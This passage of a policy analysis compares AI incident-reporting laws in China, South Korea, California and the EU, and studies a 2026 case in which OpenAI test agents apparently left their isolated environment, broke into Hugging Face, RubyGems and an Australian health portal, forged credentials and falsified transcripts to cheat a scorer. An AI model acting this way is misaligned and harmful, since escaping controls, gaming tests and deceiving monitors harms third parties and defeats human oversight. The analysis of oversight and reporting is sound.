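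The measures sort incidents into four grades, and operators must report the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates the grading guide, which includes these minimum figures. Meeting any one of them is normally enough to place an incident in the corresponding grade.

| What happened | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
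| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Personal information leaks | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

Each grade also has a catch-all for other incidents that seriously threaten or affect national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. For the lowest reportable grade, the threat or effect need only be "relatively" serious.

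The deadlines are far shorter than those in the US or EU laws. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, central government bodies two hours and everyone else four hours. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), the 30-minute limit given in some accounts of the measures applies to the authorities, who have that long to pass a report of a major or particularly major incident at critical infrastructure up to the national level.

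A report must cover the systems involved, the time and type of the incident, its effects, the response so far, the likely course of events, the suspected cause and any leads for investigators. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause can file the basic facts first and, according to China Law Library, must add the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident, including who was responsible and what it has learned.

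Operators who report late or falsely face heavier penalties if serious harm results, and those who took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment. Operators must also contractually require their security and maintenance contractors to tell them about incidents, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it did not know.

### Whether an operator would have to report an escaped model

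Suppose the escape in the earlier example, in which engineers deleted the model's outside copies the next day, had happened in China and nothing had gone offline.

The measures define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. An incident can be reportable even without an outage, because stolen data or financial loss can also qualify it. It also does not require a human attacker, since the cause could be a misconfigured test environment or a software defect. But if the copies damaged nothing and exposed nobody's data, there was arguably no incident to grade.

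The developer would probably not have to report this escape. The catch-all refers to threats as well as effects, so an official could reasonably say that a model able to escape its developer threatens national security. But the catch-all is only used to grade events that already count as incidents, and a company's lawyers could argue that a threat without harm is not an incident.

Small changes in the facts could change the result:

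- If the copied weights counted as "important data", a category in Chinese data law for information that could endanger national security or the public if it leaked, their theft could be reportable. Whether the weights of a frontier model belong in that category is unclear.
- If the model broke into another company and cleaning up cost that company 6 million yuan, the loss would pass the threshold for a relatively major incident.
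- If the model only falsified its developer's logs, it would have tampered with data, but probably not with data important enough for any reportable grade.

One strength of a general cybersecurity rule is that the victim of the break-in, also a network operator, would have to report within hours of learning about the attack, even if the developer had noticed nothing. The US state laws require only developers to report. But the victim may not know that an AI model was responsible, and the measures do not require information about AI specifically. They also apply to networks in China, so they probably would not cover a Chinese model's attack on a company abroad.

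### Filing before launch, and the rules of 2026

Chinese officials learn about many AI services before the public can use them. Interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, regulators expect providers to do both before launch.

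TC260's safety requirements for generative AI services call for assessments of training data, generated content and which questions a model refuses to answer. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. A model could pass these assessments without anyone testing whether it would resist shutdown.

The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption therefore covers internal use, where the test-environment escapes described in TC260's box would happen. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights for download counts as offering a service, which matters because Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models.

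China added to these rules in 2026, mostly for agents and companion chatbots. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose main writers work at Chinese research institutes, lists April measures on human-like AI services and a May policy document on agents. The measures took effect in mid-July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese national research centre for industrial control security. Neither the measures nor the policy document appears to require developers to report a loss of control.

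More demanding requirements may follow. In July, a later issue of the bulletin reported that the national standards authority had approved the drafting of a compulsory standard on the security of AI agents. It also quoted the state planning agency's promise to speed up work on a national AI law. Approval for drafting is an early step, and the agency gave no date for the law.

For now, some of the closest monitoring of loss of control in China comes from outside government. Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks five frontier risks, including loss of control, in more than 80 models from 16 companies. Outside testing allows comparisons between companies that their own reports rarely do, but it cannot reveal an incident inside a company.

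### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, which contains the duties most relevant to loss of control, applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that the government sets by decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do. Because the count is cumulative, the model described earlier that passed 10^26 only after reinforcement learning would probably meet the compute threshold here too.

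A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides what the submission has to contain. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, whose duties include making this submission.

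The minister receives something closer to a risk report than an incident report. Article 32 does not mention loss of control, and it sets no deadline for reporting a particular event to the government. If a model escaped and harmed nobody, the developer would have to handle the escape under its own risk-management system, and the minister might learn of it only from a later submission. South Korea's general network security law does require online service providers to report intrusions within 24 hours of discovering them, so the first party required to report an attack might be its victim, as in China.

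The act covers companies that provide AI to others or use it in products and services. A developer that used a model only for its own research could argue that Article 32 does not apply, much as it could in the EU.

### Whether officials can stop a service

Under the South Korean act, officials can demand documents and inspect a company's premises if the minister suspects that the company has not managed its risks or has not submitted its results. If they find a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it, which might in practice mean suspending a service.

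However, the minister can issue the order only if there is a violation, and a frightening report is not in itself a violation. The minister's best argument would be that Article 32 requires companies to reduce risks as well as describe them, so leaving a known danger in place breaks the law. California could not make an equivalent argument under SB 53 unless the company had broken its own framework. But the Korean act does not specify how much reduction is enough, and a company that had made some effort could contest the order.

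Companies face little financial pressure to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and it applies to disobeying an order rather than to missing a submission. The science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will impose no fines before January 2027. It said it would open investigations during this period only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

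Chinese officials have stronger powers to stop a service, but those powers are less closely tied to reports of lost control. The incident measures provide for penalties but not suspension. The 2023 rules on generative AI let officials suspend a service if its provider refuses to fix a violation or the violation is serious, and officials can also block an unfiled service from launching. Both powers are part of a system designed for public services and their content. For a model in internal use, officials would have to rely on general cybersecurity law, which lets them summon a company's managers and require them to remove a hazard. The EU's power to recall a model fits the problem of lost control more closely than anything in the Chinese or South Korean texts.

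Little is known about how either government uses these powers. The CAC does not appear to have published any incident report about a model that evaded control, or any order suspending a service for that reason. There is also no clear public record of which companies have made submissions under Article 32. Such gaps are common elsewhere. The World Internet Conference report examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

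## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The breach was the first serious test of the reporting laws in California and the EU, and neither fitted the event well. Over the next two months, the public also learned of three earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents, each time from someone other than OpenAI.

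### How the agents got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. It ran many copies of each model as agents on separate tasks. For much of this work, OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. On 12 May, one agent asked for a missing file by leaving a note in an internal software service that other agents could reach. Others began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through it.

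An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant the messages were. According to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June and OpenAI let the run continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI then blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.

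The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and by 8 July they had rebuilt the message board and regained access to the internet.

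The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

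By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Agents running a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself repeated part of the break-in and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the agents also used four accounts on other services.

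In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

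### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not say whose it was. The attackers had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models on its site and was still checking whether the attackers had reached any customers' data.

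OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. Its agents had turned back to the company's own network from 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led to an investigation, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

About eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning during much of its training, but did not run it on the evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

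Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. *The Missing Boundary* proposes a checkable test, which the breach meets because the agents took unauthorised actions that changed systems outside the company. It falls outside the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition because OpenAI stopped the agents. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, it would probably be only a Deviation, since nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" that showed such incidents were now possible.

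### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

California's SB 53 applies to models in internal use, so it did not matter that OpenAI had never released the research model. It was less clear whether the breach met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require harm that did not occur here, such as an injury. The breach could therefore qualify only under the fourth category, deception, which has several conditions.

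In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed these conditions shortly after the breach. They thought it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew at the time whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

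Two later findings strengthen the argument for deception. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. OpenAI also reported that agents had forged administrator credentials for one of its internal services. Altered transcripts could subvert monitoring and forged credentials could subvert controls, and the law mentions both monitoring and controls.

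The agents altered their transcripts to fool a test's automatic scorer, and a lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that such a scorer isn't part of a developer's "monitoring". The lawyer could also argue that forging a credential tricks a computer without necessarily making any person believe something false. But security teams rely on transcripts and access records to investigate incidents, so falsifying either can mislead them, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

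California's 15-day reporting period runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. If it was the false transcripts that made this event reportable, the period may have started only when someone found them, possibly weeks after OpenAI told the public about the breach.

### Whether the test was designed to elicit the deception

SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion probably did not apply. The test the agents were taking, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill against assigned targets. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

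The exclusion fits some of the agents' actions better than others. The forged credentials are good evidence that agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but forging credentials is an ordinary hacking technique, so OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit it. The exclusion does not cover the transcripts that agents falsified to hide cheating, because the test was not designed to elicit that, but the transcripts show tampering only on a small scale.

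### Whether the breach demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and in their view the breach fell far short of the scale of harm that the law describes.

A reasonable counterargument is that SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, although not on a catastrophic scale. The attack also lasted days and involved hundreds of agents sharing what they found. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

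After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that OpenAI's customers faced much less danger than the incident alone would imply, but also that the danger was greatest inside the company, where models run with fewer safeguards and outsiders cannot see them.

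Whether the breach demonstrated a material increase in risk depends on the comparison, which SB 53 does not specify. The models were no more dangerous on 12 July than a week earlier, so one could say that the breach revealed a risk without increasing it. Compared with what the developer previously believed, the breach probably did demonstrate a material increase, since OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused some of its training. Comparing with the developer's earlier beliefs suits a reporting law better, because an authority mainly needs to hear about events that change what people know.

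### The state's conclusion

Pho reported that California did not consider the breach to meet the law's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the original bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, said Newsom should have accepted the stricter original.

The state's reading is defensible, mainly because of the condition about catastrophic risk. A court might have reached the opposite conclusion after seeing the transcripts, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand them. The underlying problem, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and whether the event shows a higher risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. A report and an investigation should help to answer those questions. In this case, the best public evidence of deception appeared on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI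 disclosed its role.

Even if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they would not have made the breach reportable, because they use the same four categories. Their 72-hour deadline would therefore not have applied.

None of the three laws would have required a report on the earlier signs either. In late May, agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate were exchanging messages and using the internet, and in late June they gained administrator access to an internal service. Nobody had been injured, and it would have been hard to argue that these events showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Yet a report in late May would have given officials about six weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a report in late July would have come after the attack was over.

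### Whether it was a serious incident in the EU

The breach does not fit easily into the AI Act's list of harms. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure that suffered serious and irreversible disruption. If the agents had taken personal data, regulators could have argued that taking it violated people's fundamental rights, but the public accounts mention only limited private data. Damage to software and datasets may not count as damage to property.

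The European Commission's broader reading, which adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, fits this case much better. Whether such a breach includes a model's attack on somebody else matters less here, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. A breach of the computers that run a model's tests seems to relate to the model's infrastructure, whoever the attacker is. OpenAI could reply that the agents took over a cluster that supported virtual machines and that nobody has reported a theft of weights.

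*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right as long as the Commission's guidance stands, though no court has tested the guidance.

### A released model and an unreleased one

The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol during these events, and by 21 July it described only the other model as "pre-release". The release could bring the breach under the Act in two ways.

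The simpler way is to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents repeated part of the break-in and copied private data. This means that a model that was on the market, or about to be, took part in the incident. The exact day of release matters little if the Commission is right that a developer's duties begin while it is developing a model for the EU market. The EU also requires a report to describe the chain of events that led to an incident, as act legal explains, so a report about GPT-5.6 Sol would have to explain how its agents became involved, including the roles of the message board and the research model.

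The second way depends on how OpenAI built the research model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one main training run as a single model. OpenAI has said that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and went through reinforcement learning in May and June. Developers normally apply reinforcement learning after a model's main training run. If both models came from the same run, then in the Commission's view OpenAI had put an early version of the research model on sale, and Article 55 would apply to both. If they came from separate runs, OpenAI could argue that the research model was a prototype outside the Act. OpenAI's public accounts do not show which is true.

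OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, so nobody has had to decide these questions. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not enforce it until 12 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The unit that exercises the Commission's enforcement powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

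The EU's AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called their cases the first test of how far the EU's rules reach.

### The RubyGems incident

Two months before the Hugging Face breach, somebody flooded RubyGems, a public repository for Ruby software, with malicious packages. The site stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). An OpenAI agent also left the first note in the company's internal service on 12 May, though nothing published shows a connection.

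Three outside researchers identified the likely source in September, and Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. They also fetched the same sort of public information, by similar methods, as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own in another incident. Some packages also tried to steal users' access keys, and it is unclear whether they succeeded. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and said they had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

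The researchers reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems. Willison saw two possible explanations, both bad: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found the attack and not disclosed it. The EU's deadlines start when a developer learns of its model's involvement. If OpenAI first learned of this from the researchers, the Code's five days began in September, but if it knew in the summer, any report was already late.

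Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI could argue that it did not have to. A four-day pause in registrations is not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the attack did not go nearly as deep as the one on Hugging Face. But most people would consider an attempt to steal users' keys through hundreds of malicious packages a serious cybersecurity breach.

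OpenAI did file a report on a case that sounds less harmful, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story about it, and that some employees had known for weeks. It is hard to read the Act as covering the takeover of an abandoned wiki but not an attack on a working software repository. Publicity may have influenced OpenAI's decision to report more than the definition did, although RubyGems also received plenty of publicity.

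### The Australian health portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task gained access to Australian government systems, including a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

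Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructed the later events using Australian press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face breach led it to review older records. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Someone read the email the next day. The agency informed Australia's signals intelligence directorate on 15 September and did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

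OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier. Waiting for complete information is a common reason for reporting late. To address this, the EU Code asks for a short first report and regular updates.

None of the laws discussed so far clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. California would have required a report only if the event met the same conditions on deception and catastrophic risk. The European Commission's guidance might cover the breach, but a report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which would not have been obliged to share it with Australia. The state laws and the EU's rules are meant to inform the authorities who supervise developers. They do not give the victim of an attack a right to be told, although other laws, such as those on data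 breaches, sometimes do.

The delays on the Australian side also show a practical benefit of a reporting system. Under a law like California's or New York's, a developer knows which office to contact, and that office has a duty to receive the report. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency asked its first question 11 days after staff first read the email.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Report to the EU |
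|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 12 May | Outside researchers, in September | No formal report, according to the Commission |
| German wiki | Spring | Reuters, in September | Filed on an undisclosed date |
| Australian portal | 18 June | Australian government, in September | Not publicly known |
| Hugging Face | Mainly 8 to 19 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, in July | OpenAI told the AI Office |

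### What a minimal report would leave out

Even if the Hugging Face breach had clearly been reportable in California, a single sentence might have met the state form's requirement for a short statement of what happened: "During internal testing, two models left their test environment and gained access to another company's systems."

A reader of that sentence could not tell whether to be alarmed. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that such a report would leave open, including some from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The table compares several of these questions with what OpenAI and METR had voluntarily published by the end of August.

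| Question | Later answer |
|---|---|
| How hard was it to leave the test environment? | Agents had to combine several previously unknown software flaws |
| What set the behaviour off? | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Did the models have the safeguards that customers' versions have? | No, and adding the usual instructions and software can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold |
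| How long did detection take? | About eight days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Had there been earlier warnings? | Yes, from late May |
| When will the work restart? | Some research was resuming under new controls, but the largest planned training run was on hold |

These answers affect what an official might do. If the agents had escaped through a security gap that someone left open, the remedy would be better security at one company. If models become more likely to behave this way when given impossible tasks, every developer that runs difficult tests has the same problem. The early warnings suggest another remedy, which is to make sure an engineer's concerns reach someone who can stop the run.

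OpenAI could not have answered all of these questions within 15 days, let alone 72 hours. For example, the 100-fold figure comes from an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the developer has dealt with the emergency. They would also give officials investigative powers, since nobody can list every relevant question in advance. The EU's reporting rules come closer to this proposal because they require a final report that identifies the root cause.

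### Disclosure without a clear duty

The same events could be taken as evidence that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, sooner than any of the laws would have required. It then published a technical report and let outside researchers read unredacted transcripts. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. No law described so far would have led to the publication of anything like METR's 91-page report, and a company that feared a fine might have disclosed less and had its lawyers write the disclosure.

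This is a fair point about the quality of what OpenAI published, but it is less convincing about whether other incidents would become public in the same way. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by unknown AI agents, many people were trying to identify them, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. OpenAI was slower when there was less pressure. It confirmed its agents' part in the wiki and RubyGems incidents only after outsiders had exposed them, and it took almost a month to tell Australia what it had found.

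When access is voluntary, the company also sets the terms. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and these excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that, in making some editorial decisions, it considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again. An inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

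Voluntary disclosure can also put the more open company at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, firms that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than firms that do not. Readers now know a great deal about how OpenAI's monitoring failed in July and very little about similar failures at companies that have published less. Requiring all companies to disclose such failures would reduce this disadvantage. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before.

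## California's revision of its law after the breach

By early December 2026, California had not changed SB 53's list of reportable incidents, but OpenAI, the governor and a panel of experts had proposed changes since August. Some of these would let the state restrict AI development as well as monitor it. The attorney general had also sued OpenAI under older laws that apply whether or not a company failed to report.

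### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, a month after disclosing its part in the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), no other major AI company had called for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

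OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the warning signs in late May, when agents were exchanging forbidden messages and using the internet. It probably also excludes a model copying its own weights to a rented server. Unless the legislature also widened SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect conduct that met OpenAI's definition and still have no duty to report it.

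Some people suspected OpenAI of a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who pointed out that OpenAI's competitors might be less able to absorb the cost of new rules. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", delayed research and used a meaningful amount of computing power. It opposed state regulation in 2025. 김 (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, reports that the company now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt core safety standards that later become the basis for a national standard.

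The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the proposed rule is bad. Anyone who trains a model above SB 53's compute threshold is already spending heavily, and the legislature could limit the new duty to companies with revenue above $500 million, as it did with most of the existing duties.

### What the governor ordered

Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. A governor can direct state agencies but cannot rewrite a statute, so the order imposes no duties on AI companies. It sets the state's Government Operations Agency three deadlines:

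- By 16 November 2026, the agency had to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting Cal OES and national experts.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the criteria and application procedures for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that review AI models for safety risks.
- By 1 December 2027, it must finish the first stage of its work on a state registry of AI auditors and begin the next.

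The 2027 deadlines speed up two laws that Newsom had signed earlier in September, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on auditors. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had criticised SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which left enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The new laws should produce people qualified to check compliance, but they do not appear to require frontier developers to hire them, since the order lists compulsory verification among the ideas for the agency to study.

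The agency had to assess the feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four changes:

- Critical safety incidents would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported.
- An independent organisation's standards would govern the verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Large developers would host verification organisations in their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations.
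- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and a verification organisation would keep checking that it worked.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that the kill switch revives part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order's approach to incidents is sensible but backward-looking, because a definition written to cover the incidents of summer 2026 would include the Hugging Face breach but could miss new kinds of failure.

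### The November recommendations

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them. According to the governor's release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. These changes would address one of SB 53's main weaknesses, that each developer writes its own safety rules.

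The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor.

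| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53's incident reports, due within 15 days | In force |
| Framework for verification organisations (SB 813) | Law, with criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law, with the first stage due by 1 December 2027 |
| Wider incident reporting, with a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents | Recommended |
| State safety standards and compulsory independent testing | Recommended |
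| Power to order an emergency shutdown | Recommended |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommended |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Recommended |

None of the recommendations can take effect without further action, and most would need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

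A shutdown power is useful only if someone knows that a model needs shutting down. The alert that exposed the July breach came roughly eight days after the breach began, and state officials would have had no reason to use a shutdown power before then. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a problem and kept going, as OpenAI did in late June when it let the run continue after a monitoring tool had flagged the agents. It would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

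The power to cap self-improvement would restrict development more directly, and its effect would depend heavily on how self-improvement is defined. The governor's release describes a model that designs its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each step, even if the model did almost all the work. The recommendations also call for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure.

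The panel also considered who should choose the auditors. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The state would therefore license auditors, be able to revoke their licences, and consider assigning them to evaluations itself. Illinois's audit law bans financial ties between auditor and developer but lets the developer choose its auditor.

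### Seven proposed amendments to the reporting rules

LawAI, which published Herbosch's analysis of the EU rules, has drafted more specific changes to SB 53. It proposes seven, in order of priority.

| Amendment | Defect it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make listed events reportable whether or not they cause harm | Three of the four triggers need harm, and the fourth needs a judgement about catastrophic risk |
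| Let Cal OES add new categories by regulation | Covering a new kind of incident takes a new statute |
| Cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models | Models trained with less than 10^26 operations fall outside the duty |
| Add near misses and other events the developer considers material to public safety, public health or national security | A fixed list will miss some worrying events |
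| Let Cal OES investigate | Initial reports contain little, and Cal OES cannot demand more |
| Replace internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports | A developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly |
| Let Cal OES share reports more widely and warn other developers | Other companies may not hear about a failure that could also affect them |

The first of the amendments would do the most to fix the problem the breach exposed. Its list includes unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could usually tell whether one of these had happened without judging what the model intended or how close the world had come to a catastrophe.

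This list, combined with the panel's 48-hour deadline, could have produced a much earlier warning. If OpenAI's engineers had confirmed on 27 May that isolated agents were using the internet, the company would have had to report it by 29 May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The shorter deadline alone would not have required a report, because SB 53 did not treat the event as an incident.

If developers have to report only the incidents they discover, they may also have an incentive not to look for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

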